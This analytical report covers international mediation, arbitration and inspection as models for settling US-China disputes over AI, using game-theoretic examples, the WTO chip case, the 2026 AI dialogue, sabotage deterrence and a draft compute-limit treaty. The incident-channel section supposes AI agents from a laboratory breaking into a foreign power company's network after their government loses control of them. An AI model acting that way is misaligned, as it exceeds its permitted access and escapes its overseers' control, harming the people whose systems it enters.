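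Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the country was under threat of attack, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). A government with something to hide could use the threat as an excuse, but refusing would also make sense for one that fears being bombed again. American aircraft struck an Iranian missile site on 17 November, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026). Two days later, the United States and the E3 accused Iran of "stonewalling", Murphy reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026).

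An inspection agreement could deal with part of this problem by forbidding attacks on declared sites while inspectors are working there, and by letting inspectors confirm how much material exists before they disclose its exact location. Neither measure would help much if Iran did not trust the attackers to honor the agreement. On 12 November, Iran's Assembly of Experts, a senior clerical body, urged the leadership to consider leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to *AP*, a Russian-language report from The Insider. Withdrawal would remove the main legal basis for the IAEA's inspections.

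## Do standing mechanisms reduce arming and war?

A third party can affect rivals even before a dispute starts, because rivals who expect it to step in may arm more or less heavily than they otherwise would. Game theorists have modelled how rivals choose how much to arm, and other researchers have counted how often third parties succeed across hundreds of disputes.

### Arming in secret

*Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization* (Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues, 2019) treats war as the eventual punishment for arming and entering a dispute, so a procedure that makes war less likely also makes arming less risky. It cites research suggesting that some weak groups have started conflicts because they expected foreign powers to intervene on humanitarian grounds.

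In the model, two sides dispute a prize worth 1. Each first decides in secret whether to stay weak or pay to become strong. Both then demand a share of the prize at the same time. If the demands add up to 1 or less, each side gets what it demanded plus half of anything left over. If they add up to more than 1, the sides fight, and war shrinks the prize to *v*.

Suppose *v* is 0.8 and a strong side beats a weak one with probability 0.75. War between them is worth 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6 to the strong side and 0.2 to the weak one. If the two sides are equally strong, each has an even chance of winning, so war is worth 0.4 to each.

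A strong side would accept an equal split if it knew that its rival was strong too, because 0.5 is better than the 0.4 it expects from war. It would rather fight a weak rival, because war is then worth 0.6. If it thinks the rival is strong with probability *q*, it values war at 0.4*q* + 0.6(1 − *q*), which is more than 0.5 whenever *q* is below one half.

Suppose becoming strong costs 0.06. In the most peaceful outcome both sides can sustain, strong sides demand 0.6 and weak sides demand 0.4. Two weak sides split the prize equally, and a weak side gives way to a strong one. The sides fight only if both are strong.

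Against either kind of rival, being strong is worth 0.1 more than being weak, unless it leads to war. If it does, arming gains nothing, because a strong side gets 0.4 from fighting a strong rival and a weak side would have got 0.4 by giving way. Arming itself takes 0.06 off a side's payoff, so it breaks even when an armed side has a 40 per cent chance of ending up at war. Everybody would arm if that chance were lower, and nobody would if it were higher. Each side therefore arms with probability 40 per cent, and war breaks out in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16 per cent of disputes.

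### How direct talks can backfire

If the two sides meet after arming but before making their demands, each can tell the other whether it is strong, without offering proof. A weak side could gain by bluffing, but it might then have to fight a strong rival. If this danger is large enough, weak sides tell the truth. Two strong sides that recognise each other can then sometimes agree on an equal split. If they always did so, bluffing would be safe and nobody would believe a claim of strength.

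Suppose the talks settle one in ten of the clashes between strong sides. If both sides armed as often as before, the risk of war would fall from 16 to 14.4 per cent. But an armed side would then face only a 36 per cent chance of war, below the 40 per cent at which arming breaks even, so both sides arm more often. The chance returns to 40 per cent when each side arms with probability 44.4 per cent, which brings the overall risk of war to 0.444 × 0.4 = 17.8 per cent. The talks therefore make war less likely between two rivals of given strength, but raise the overall risk because rivals arm more often.

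Meirowitz and colleagues prove that this holds for any direct talks that make a given dispute less likely to end in war, as long as the cost of arming is moderate and strength brings a large enough advantage in war.

### What a mediator can keep hidden

The mediator in the model has no intelligence service, money or troops. She speaks to each side separately, keeps what she hears confidential and proposes a settlement that either side may refuse. If both sides are weak, she proposes an equal split. If one is strong and the other weak, she usually proposes 0.6 for the strong side and 0.4 for the weak one, but sometimes proposes an equal split. If both are strong, she sometimes proposes an equal split and otherwise ends the mediation, and they fight.

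A strong side that receives the equal offer cannot tell whether its rival is strong or weak. In this example, the mediator chooses how often to make the offer so that the two are equally likely. War is then worth 0.5 to the strong side, so it accepts. If it had learned in direct talks that its rival was weak, it would have held out for 0.6.

With arming still at 40 per cent, direct talks raise a strong side's expected payoff from 0.46 to 0.464 and leave a weak side's at 0.46. The mediator raises the weak side's payoff to 0.47 and leaves the strong side's at 0.46. With the mediator, staying weak becomes the better choice, so arming falls.

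| | Risk of war if arming stays at 40% | Arming once both sides adjust | Risk of war once both sides adjust |
|---|---|---|---|
| No talks | 16% | 40% | 16% |
| Direct talks | 14.4% | 44.4% | 17.8% |
| Mediator | 10% | 36.4% | 10.9% |

The risk of war under mediation rises slightly as arming falls. When strong rivals are rarer, bluffing is less risky for a weak side, so the mediator has to walk away more often to deter it.

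The mediator in the model tries only to settle the dispute in front of her. Meirowitz and colleagues show that a third party with the wider aim of discouraging arming could do no better if, like the mediator, it had no independent information or money.

### How far the result carries

The model does not include inspectors. The two sides arm in secret, which lets the mediator keep a strong side unsure of its rival's strength. Arming cannot deter an attack in the model, though it might if each side could see the other's forces. Meirowitz and colleagues say their results hold if each side knows something about the other's strength, as long as some uncertainty remains. But they leave open whether inspections or espionage would lead to more or less arming. The proof therefore does not cover an AI agreement built around inspectors.

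The model also assumes that the two sides accept the mediator's procedure beforehand and do not go back to bargaining on their own if she gives up. The result still holds if there is a small chance that they do. It does not rely on enforcement, since either side can reject her proposal and fight. The model has no later period in which one side has grown stronger, so it leaves out the commitment problem.

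In the example, the middle range of arming costs is narrow, from 0.05 to about 0.067. Governments could not measure their own position that finely, and the percentages are not forecasts. But the example does show that a procedure can produce a better result in every dispute it handles than the same rivals would have reached without it, and still lead to more wars overall.

Meirowitz and colleagues note that *q* could instead stand for the amount a side invests in an uncertain military technology, which makes that side strong with probability *q* and otherwise leaves it weak. It then no longer matters whether the rival can see the investment. This reading suits AI better than secret rearmament does, because two governments might know roughly what each other's AI companies spend on computing and still not know whether those companies have achieved a breakthrough. On this reading, direct talks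 about capabilities could encourage both governments to spend more, because a side that achieved a breakthrough would be less likely to end up at war with a rival that had also achieved one.

Whether a mediator helps also depends on what the two sides are uncertain about. A mediator with no private information helps when each side is hiding its strength, because that strength affects what the other can expect from fighting. According to earlier work that Meirowitz and colleagues discuss, such a mediator adds nothing if each side is hiding only how much a war would hurt it. A mediator between AI rivals would therefore be more useful if they were unsure of the strength of each other's systems than if they were unsure of each other's resolve.

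### Whether a binding award does better

*Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) finds that a mediator prevents war as often as an arbitrator, even though only the arbitrator can enforce decisions. It compares the two in nearly the same model and takes as given the chance that each side is strong.

In the example with 40 per cent of sides strong, an arbitrator does best by awarding a strong side 0.575 when its rival is weak. The strong side learns from the award that its rival is weak and would rather fight for 0.6, so the award must be enforced. A mediator cannot impose 0.575, but she can propose 0.6 three times out of four and an equal split the fourth time, which averages 0.575. The strong side accepts both offers, for the reason already given. The risk of war is 10 per cent with either the arbitrator or the mediator.

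This comparison makes arbitration between states look more effective than it is, because the arbitrator in the model can enforce awards and actual arbitrators between great powers cannot. Actual arbitrators also usually publish their reasons, which can reveal which side has the weaker bargaining position. An arbitrator who can neither enforce a decision nor conceal the basis for it lacks the advantages of both figures in the model. The comparison also covers only the risk of war over something that can be shared in any proportion. A government that wants to know whether a rival has broken a treaty cannot find out from a deliberately vague compromise.

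Hörner and colleagues find that without a believable threat to quit, an arbitrator achieves nothing in their model and a mediator does no better than direct talks. If an arbitrator always imposed a peaceful division, weak sides would claim to be strong, and everyone would get 0.5 on average. A strong side can expect 0.52 from fighting, so it would refuse to take part.

Real mediators probably would not carry out this threat. When both sides have truthfully reported that they are strong, the mediator knows that war would give each of them only 0.4 and that both would accept 0.5. Yet in the example, once arming has adjusted, she must walk away from more than four in five such pairs. Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, objected that earlier models of this kind treat the mediator as an automaton. A real mediator wants to prevent conflict and would not deliberately cause it just after learning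 enough to avoid it.

Meirowitz and colleagues answer that experienced mediators protect a reputation for keeping to their own rules. They interviewed Gianluca Esposito, a Council of Europe official who took part in mediations connected with the Bosnian war. He told them that mediators understand the value of a credible threat to leave if the parties persist with excessive demands. That is one practitioner's opinion, and leaving over excessive demands is easier than leaving when a deal is plainly available. An agreement made in advance could help by ending the mediation automatically at a deadline, so the mediator would not have to decide whether to leave.

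*Mediating Conflict in the Lab* (Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila, 2020) gives some support to each side of this argument. In the experiment, pairs of people negotiated over a shared resource, and each person's secret strength determined the payoffs if they fought. Some pairs sent messages about their strength to each other, and others sent them to a mediator. People were more honest with the mediator, as the theory predicts, but peace was no more common. The mediator's best plan works only if nearly everyone tells the truth, and a few bluffs were enough to make it fail.

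### Why a biased mediator may be believed

The mediator in these models knows only what the two sides tell her. Many real mediators have their own sources, and part of their job is to warn one side that the other will fight. In 1982, after Argentina seized the Falkland Islands, US Secretary of State Alexander Haig sent an envoy to tell General Galtieri that Britain would fight. Galtieri replied, "The British won't fight." In 1999, while NATO was bombing Serbia, the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin went to Belgrade. Russian officials warned Slobodan Milošević to take the threat of a ground invasion seriously, and he accepted NATO's terms.

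Kydd attributes the difference to what each mediator wanted. Haig sympathised with Britain, so he would have given the same warning even if Britain had been bluffing. Russia's warning was more credible because Russia sympathised with Serbia and would have been glad to tell Milošević to hold out.

A neutral mediator has the same difficulty as Haig. If she cares only about peace, she will always want the side in possession to offer more, because a larger offer is more likely to satisfy its opponent.

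In Kydd's numerical example, the mediator has a strong temptation to lie. One side holds 60 per cent of something, its rival holds the rest, and the holder does not know whether the rival would fight for more. The mediator has evidence about how ready the rival is to fight, which is correct 60 per cent of the time. Suppose it suggests that the rival is reluctant. If she says so and the holder believes her, the holder offers the rival 50 per cent, and she expects war with a probability of 20 per cent. If she says instead that the rival is ready to fight, and is believed, the holder offers about 58 per cent and the risk falls to about 3 per cent. A mediator who wants only peace will therefore lie, and the holder, who can work this out, will ignore her. With these numbers, she is believable only if she cares at least 78 per cent as much as the holder does about how much the holder keeps.

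The two cases have other explanations. Serbia had been under bombardment for more than two months when it gave way, whereas Argentina had not yet come under serious attack. Milošević may also have realised that Russia was not going to help him, whatever he thought of its honesty. Kydd acknowledges a rival account in which Russia no longer shared Milošević's aims and the invasion threat was unimportant.

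Biased mediators are also poorly suited to other tasks. Kydd's later paper, *When Can Mediators Build Trust?* (2006), examines mediators who try to persuade two wary parties to cooperate. In a single round of dealings, a mediator who leans towards one side is ineffective, and so is one who wants only cooperation. The mediator must care about the issue but hold a moderate position on it, and must not be too averse to conflict.

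A well-meaning referee might lie, which is a reason for an AI agreement to give the referee evidence that others can check. If both governments can inspect meter readings, they don't have to rely on anyone's motives as they would with a mediator's private warning. In a draft of the militarisation paper, Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues (2013) mention a statistical study in which hard sources of information proved very influential. A warning about whether a rival would really attack is much harder to verify, and it might be more believable from the accused government's own ally than from the referee.

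### What the records show

The political scientist Barbara Koremenos reported in 2007 that only about half the treaties in a random sample, on subjects from trade to security, contained a procedure for settling disputes. Treaties were more likely to have one when their parties faced uncertainty or had strong incentives to cheat. States therefore seem to add these procedures where they expect trouble.

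Third parties also often mediate in crises between states. Hörner and colleagues cite data from the International Crisis Behavior project, which catalogues these crises, showing that mediators took part in 30 per cent of them from 1918 to 2001 and 46 per cent from 1990 to 2001. Individual states made up less than a third of the mediators. Arbitration and court proceedings are much rarer. According to Meirowitz and colleagues, states have brought a little over 30 territorial disputes to an international adjudicator since the First World War.

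In several studies, disputes turned out better when a third party was involved. Kydd cites a study of 640 disputes between states after 1945, in which mediation and communication were associated with less escalation and more peaceful settlements. He also cites Barbara Walter's study of civil wars, in which governments and rebels were 39 per cent more likely to bargain successfully with a mediator's help. He adds that in most statistical studies, researchers assume that mediation works and examine only which kinds work best.

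Christopher Gelpi's study of crises from 1918 to 1988 found that the side challenging the status quo did worse when it had an alliance with the mediator. Kydd's model of mediator bias predicts this, since a friendly mediator can persuade its own side to concede. But an ally can also threaten to withdraw support, and Gelpi's explanation was that allied mediators restrain their partners. The data do not show whether the challengers gave way because they believed the mediator or because they needed its support.

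Binding methods have a good record in the disputes that reach them. In a 2010 article, Stephen Gent and Megan Shannon compared attempts to settle claims over territory, maritime areas and rivers, and found that arbitration and court judgments ended claims more often than methods that left the parties free to refuse. This is compatible with the finding that a mediator can match an arbitrator, because that finding assumes an ideal mediator and concerns only whether war breaks out. A court order can also make it easier for a state to justify giving up land to its own public.

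Peace that a mediator arranges may not last. In *Agreement without Peace?* (2008), Kyle Beardsley used records of international crises to compare what happened soon after mediation with what happened years later. Mediation helped the parties reach agreements and calm the immediate crisis, but in the longer run the crisis was more likely to return. He argues that a mediator can push the parties into terms they would not otherwise accept, and that these terms stop suiting them when the pressure ends or their relative strength changes. In an AI race, relative strength might change within months, so a mediated agreement could break down sooner.

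None of this evidence settles whether rivals arm more when they expect a referee. The studies begin once a dispute or crisis exists, an approach that Meirowitz and colleagues set out to challenge. Their data would therefore omit any quarrels that never became crises because mediation had discouraged arming. Researchers could also see direct talks calm particular crises but miss the extra crises those talks had helped cause, if they encouraged arming.

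### Disputes that states can afford to lose

Even the figures on settlement may mislead, because governments choose which disputes to submit to a referee. Suppose there are 100 disputes, 50 minor and 50 over vital interests. With or without a referee, 80 per cent of the minor disputes and 20 per cent of the vital ones end peacefully. If governments submit 40 of the minor disputes and only 10 of the vital ones, 68 per cent of the submitted disputes will end peacefully, compared with 32 per cent of the others, even though the referee has no effect.

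| | Minor disputes | Vital disputes | Settled peacefully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted to the referee | 40 | 10 | 34 of 50 (68%) |
| Not submitted | 10 | 40 | 16 of 50 (32%) |

A researcher who could not tell minor disputes from vital ones would conclude that the referee had more than doubled the chance of peace. Researchers try to correct for this by comparing disputes with similar histories, balances of power and territory at stake, but they cannot observe how much each government cares about winning or whether it has already decided to give way. A leader who wants to abandon a claim may go to court to have someone else to blame, and the court then gets credit for a decision the government had already made.

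Selection bias can also make third parties look less effective than they are. If governments call mediators mainly when war is close, mediated crises will often end badly even if the mediators help. The same bias could account for part of Beardsley's result, since the conflicts that are hardest to resolve may be more likely to attract mediators and to resume later. It explains less well why mediation is followed by calm at first and renewed conflict later.

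A treaty that lets one party start proceedings alone removes some of this choice. Governments can still refuse to sign or ignore the result, as Argentina did in 1978.

AI rivals would probably bring minor disputes to the referee first, such as a late report or a disagreement about how to count computer chips. A long record of obeying the referee in such cases would build useful habits, but it would be weak evidence that either side would obey an order to stop a training run that it expected would win the race.

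## The United States and China on AI

When the United States and China began to dispute AI chip sales, both already belonged to the World Trade Organization (WTO), a neutral forum that could rule on the dispute. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them. Two months later China filed a complaint at the WTO.

### A complaint about chips

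China's complaint, DS615, invoked agreements on goods, services, investment and intellectual property, according to *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies*, a case page of the Office of the United States Trade Representative. Among other things, China accused the United States of treating it worse than other trading partners.

WTO cases start with talks between the two governments. China requested these talks on 12 December, according to *China initiates dispute at WTO over US sanctions in CHIPS Act* (Kanth, 2022). This stage lasts 60 days, according to the trade publication SupplyChainBrain. If the talks fail, the complainant can ask for a panel, normally of three people, to decide the case. The accused government can block the first request, but the second succeeds unless every WTO member, including the complainant, opposes it. Members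 adopt a panel's report under the same rule. Like the Iran snapback, the rule lets the process continue unless there is a decision to stop it.

Nobody can force the losing government to comply, though the WTO can let the winner retaliate with tariffs. Compliance can be very slow. The United States lost a case about Japanese steel in 2001, and in 2023 American officials were still presenting progress reports on it, in a series that had reached its 235th addendum (USTR, *Statements by the United States*, 2023).

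The United States denies that the WTO may judge the chip controls. The main agreement on trade in goods lets a government take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, in circumstances that include war or another emergency in international relations. The United States reads "it considers" to mean that each government decides for itself what is necessary. In its enforcement priorities for 2023, USTR claimed to have held for over 70 years that "issues of national security cannot be reviewed in WTO dispute settlement". When Taiwan, which had 26 per cent of global semiconductor revenue, asked to join the talks on the chip case, American officials repeated this position in a reply published by USTR.

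WTO panels have held that they can review a government's claim that it acted for national security. In 2019, a panel in a case between Ukraine and Russia held that it could check whether there really was an emergency. On 9 December 2022, three days before China's complaint about chips, another panel rejected the United States' security defence of its tariffs on steel and aluminium.

The American case was probably stronger for chips than for steel, because the security exception also covers goods supplied directly or indirectly to a military establishment, and armed forces want advanced AI chips. A panel might have ruled for the United States. But if Washington had accepted a panel's authority over the chip controls, it would have struggled to deny that authority in the next security case.

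### An appeal that nobody can hear

China had another reason to doubt that a ruling would help. A government that loses before a WTO panel can appeal to the Appellate Body, which needs three members to hear a case. The United States has blocked new appointments for years, complaining that the Appellate Body exceeded its powers, and since December 2019 the body has had too few members to hear new appeals. A panel's report does not become binding while an appeal is pending, so the loser can suspend the ruling indefinitely by appealing.

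A government that loses at the WTO only has to file a notice of appeal to block the ruling, as the United States did with the steel and aluminium rulings in January 2023. To reject the Beagle Channel award, by contrast, Argentina had to declare it void and accept the blame.

USTR still listed the chip case as pending in January 2026, more than three years after China's complaint, and China seems never to have asked for a panel. China may have preferred to leave the security exception untested, since it cites security for its own export controls on critical minerals. The complaint let China state its objection publicly but did not slow the US chip controls.

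### Geneva and Lima

The two governments have made more progress on AI in direct talks. In November 2023, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to start government talks on the risks of AI, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their technology industry. The two sides issued no joint statement and did not hold a second round before Biden left office.

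Biden and Xi reached a narrow understanding in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither leader gave up much, because neither had an obvious reason to hand that decision to a machine. The understanding also included no means of verification, which would be difficult because satellite photographs of missile silos don't show what software a general relies on when he advises the president.

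A government planning to cheat could also have promised to keep nuclear weapons under human control, so the promise is weak evidence of either side's intentions. It may still help officials in each government who oppose automating nuclear command, because they can cite their own leader's commitment.

### The incident channel of September 2026

Donald Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026 and again in Washington that September. Shortly before the second meeting, their economic negotiators held the first session of a new AI dialogue. Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent lead both the dialogue and the trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the session was part of the eighth round of the trade talks.

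Linking the AI dialogue to trade brought in senior leaders and regular meetings. But a dispute over tariffs could now interrupt discussion of AI accidents, much as an attack in Kashmir led India to abandon hearings about a dam.

The governments published their texts separately, and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. Both texts provide for an exchange of views on risks and benefits, another session in November ("by November" in the American text), and a communication channel for incidents. The American text calls the technology "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers, and the Chinese text calls it AI. The White House says in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) that the two presidents agreed to use the American term. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) does not use that term.

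Bessent has since described the channel as a way for either government to promptly warn the other of a serious incident involving its own models. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that the public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning.

The published texts also leave out most of what is needed to settle a dispute. They do not define an incident, so each government decides what to report. They name no one to investigate or to decide who was at fault, and neither government has to pause a training run or preserve evidence after a warning. Because no third party is involved, the channel is not a neutral dispute mechanism. If the accuser in the training-run case used it to ask about the unexplained power consumption, the accused could deny everything and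 continue the run.

### What a warning can prove

The channel could be more useful after an accident, when the sender wants the other side to know the truth. Suppose AI agents from an American laboratory break into the network of a Chinese power company. China at first thinks an accident and an attack equally likely. An attacker will seldom warn its victim beforehand, but a government that has lost control of its agents may want to.

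In the invented figures below, an attacker sends a warning 5 per cent of the time. A government that has had an accident sends one 60 per cent of the time if the two sides have agreed which incidents to report, but only 20 per cent of the time if they have not, because officials may decide the incident is too small to mention.

| | Chance it was an accident, with an agreed threshold | Chance it was an accident, without one |
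|---|---|---|
| China receives a warning before it finds the intruder | 92% | 80% |
| China receives no warning | 30% | 46% |

A warning reassures China whether or not the governments have agreed on a threshold for reporting accidents. The threshold matters more when no warning arrives. If they have agreed on one, silence is suspicious, which gives the United States a good reason to report its accidents. Without one, silence barely changes China's estimate of 50 per cent. However, a clear threshold also makes a government look guilty if it failed to notice its own accident. An explanation sent after China has found the intruder would prove little even with an agreed threshold, because an attacker would also call it an accident.

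Crisis communication also depends on the other side answering. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Regular test messages about minor incidents would at least show whether officials on the other side respond. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), of the Institute for Security and Technology, argue for making a habit of talking before a crisis.

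### Shenzhen

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in charge. He had previously suggested that later talks could cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

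Six days after the speech, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reported that the rule was written by the National Security Council and the Treasury, which Bessent runs. His department was therefore restricting China's access to computing power while he prepared to discuss AI risks with He. His interest in preventing accidents may still be sincere, but Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that the United States wants calm while it extends its lead.

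Trump and Xi met for an hour on 19 November at a summit in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. His wording left the agreement's scope unclear because he referred first to "any military decisions" and later only to a "major military operation", as reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. An AI system that picks targets within an operation already under way might violate the first version but comply with the second.

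VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the summit included the agreement. In the more general Chinese account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The understanding covers more than the nuclear one of 2024, but its public record is weaker, consisting mainly of one American official's account.

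Trump's position is unclear. Mint cites a Fox News report in which he said that both he and Xi wanted regulations. VOA reported that he also said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". He may want rules that the two governments agree on themselves, but not rules from an international body. China's foreign ministry, by contrast, wants the United Nations to have a central role.

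The two governments have confirmed the next session of the dialogue for 27 November, according to United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper. Officials from both sides have been settling the agenda and participants. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December.

### Stability through sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025), relies on threats, while other proposals rely on agreements. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. They argue that a state racing for superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, would endanger its rivals. It could dominate them if it kept control of the system, and everyone might suffer if it lost control. The rivals would therefore have good reason to wreck the project before it finishes.

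A state trying to stop a rival's AI project could begin with espionage. An insider or a hacker could then quietly spoil the training, and if that failed, a cyberattack could shut down the data centre's power or cooling. Bombing the site would be the last resort. Hendrycks and his co-authors call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think that the leading states are already in it. Each side should refrain from an all-out bid for AI dominance because it expects the other to sabotage the attempt.

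This would prevent the shift in power that causes the commitment problem in Powell's model, so nobody would have to trust a promise or an arbitrator.

But the rival still has to judge whether a project is dangerous. Suppose it would lose 100 units if a dangerous project were finished, and sabotage would always work but lead to retaliation in which it would lose 20. The rival is then better off sabotaging any project that it thinks has more than a 20 per cent chance of being dangerous. If strange electricity readings led it to estimate that chance at 30 per cent in 100 cases, it would attack all 100 projects, including 70 harmless ones.

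Now suppose an inspector visits first. The inspector clears 90 per cent of harmless projects, and wrongly clears 20 per cent of dangerous ones.

| In 100 suspicious cases | Harmless projects attacked | Dangerous projects attacked | Dangerous projects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No inspector | 70 | 30 | 0 |
| Inspector visits first | 7 | 24 | 6 |

After a clean report, the chance that a project is dangerous falls to about 9 per cent, so the rival no longer gains by attacking. It has to accept missing six dangerous projects to avoid 63 unnecessary attacks and the retaliation that would follow. A government that thinks one missed project would be fatal may refuse that trade-off, and would then attack regardless of what the inspector reported.

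The owner of a harmless project also has a reason to hesitate over inspections, because an inspector who confirms what a site contains may also reveal where to attack it. This is part of Iran's difficulty with inspections. The standoff depends on data centres staying vulnerable, so a company that moves its servers underground to protect them from thieves could appear to be preparing to break out.

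The two sides can also dispute the facts after something breaks. Large training runs fail for ordinary reasons such as faulty hardware, and covert sabotage works best if it looks like one of those failures. An operator whose run fails during a tense week may blame a foreign government that did nothing. That government could send a denial through the incident channel, but neither side would have anyone to examine the machines.

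### The objections and the replies

In the RAND commentary *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) question the comparison between nuclear deterrence and threats to sabotage a rival's AI project. In nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack, but a state threatening sabotage has to strike before its rival has done any harm, so the threat could encourage preventive attacks. They also doubt that sabotage would reliably stop a project, since its owner could spread the work among several sites or protect them better.

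In *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), Peter Wildeford's main concern is that no single event, as unmistakable as a missile launch, shows that an AI project has become intolerable. The rival may notice too late, or sabotage a project that was still far from that point. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute responds to a similar problem in *Refining MAIM* (2025). Hendrycks and his co-authors worry most about AI systems that rapidly design better successors, but waiting for this to begin may leave no time to act. Abecassis therefore suggests intervening at an earlier stage that outsiders can observe more easily.

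Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They argue that deterrence can work without a perfectly clear line, as it did during the Cold War, and that a project with huge data centres and many employees would be hard to hide from foreign intelligence services. They also argue that sabotage that only delayed a project could still be worthwhile if it gave governments time to negotiate.

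The reply is fairly persuasive about large projects, which are hard to hide completely, but weaker on false alarms. If the line is unclear, a cautious government may stay well short of it, but a frightened one may attack a project that has not reached it. Employee leaks can show that something important is happening without showing that it is dangerous.

If Fearon is right that even very advanced AI could not disarm a well-prepared nuclear power, China and the United States have much less reason to bomb each other's data centres.

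*Superintelligence Strategy* leaves room for a neutral arbiter. It recommends that governments explain their escalation plans in advance, build data centres away from cities, and use AI systems to inspect each other's projects without exposing secrets to people. Sabotage could then be the penalty for breaking an inspection agreement. It would be faster than sanctions and could stop a training run before it finished, but it would be much more likely to start a war.

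### How much the relationship can bear

American officials have so far kept their ambitions small. Bessent warned in his speech that the two governments "should harbor no illusions" about their differences. He has also argued that American laboratories must stay ahead to defend against dangerous Chinese models, which leaves little room for any agreement that would slow those laboratories down.

George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, made a related case for modest steps in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. He thought farm trade would be much easier to advance than AI or chips, and that quick results there could build trust. This resembles the small first exchange in Kydd's model and has the same weakness. A government planning to cheat on AI would lose little by buying more soybeans, so even years of good behaviour over farm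 trade would reveal little about its AI plans.

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council wants the military understanding to specify which decisions people must make. He told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure may otherwise come to rely on machine recommendations, and that China's army wants AI partly to act faster than its opponents. He also said that analysts still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war. Without such scenarios, negotiators will struggle to agree on which incidents are serious enough to report.

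Some American politicians want to go much further. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, has called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. If the United States paused alone, China could catch up or overtake it, so her proposal would need something like the inspections in the draft treaty discussed in the next section.

Gilad Abiri, writing in the Chinese news outlet Caixin on 24 November, proposes a step between these positions, which is for the dialogue to next take up what developers must do before they release a system. Bessent already expects the two sides to compare testing methods, so this would not require an entirely new negotiation. Each government could enforce the rules on its own companies, without foreign inspectors. But rules that apply only at release would not cover a model that its owner trains in secret and never releases,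 like the one the accuser suspects in the remote data centre.

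## A draft AI treaty and its referee

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning large-scale training itself, so as to cover secret training as well. Its four authors, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, fear that superintelligence built with current methods could lead to human extinction. They argue that even a 10 per cent chance of this would justify halting its development, for decades if necessary, but concede that the political will for such a treaty does not exist. The draft is still worth studying for readers who do not share the fear, because it specifies who may complain, who investigates and who decides.

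### Limits that an inspector can count

The draft measures a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it uses. It bans runs above 10²⁴ operations, requires advance approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and does not restrict smaller ones. The upper limit is slightly below what developers used in 2025 for models near the state of the art. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations.

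The draft also restricts hardware, because nobody can count operations in a building they have not found. Any group of chips with more computing power than sixteen of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) must be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Governments have 120 days to find and register all such groups, and must update the register at least every 90 days.

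These rules spare a referee some hard questions. An undeclared group of chips above the limit is a violation whatever it is computing. The draft also presumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so the accuser does not have to prove intent. American and Soviet officials argued for years about the purpose of the Krasnoyarsk radar, but they agreed that it existed, which would have been enough to settle the matter under a rule like this one.

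A Coalition Technical Body runs the monitoring. In an emergency, its director-general can immediately tighten the limits for thirty days, and the body can order a pause in a training run it is monitoring. An Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China, sits above the technical body. The council can act only if both countries agree, and either can veto any of the technical body's decisions.

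### A complaint about a smelter

Suppose Chinese satellites show that a closed aluminium smelter in the American Midwest is warm again, although no raw material is arriving. Scher and colleagues would check smelters, among other places, because smelters already have power lines large enough for a big data centre. China suspects that the building holds 10,000 undeclared H100s.

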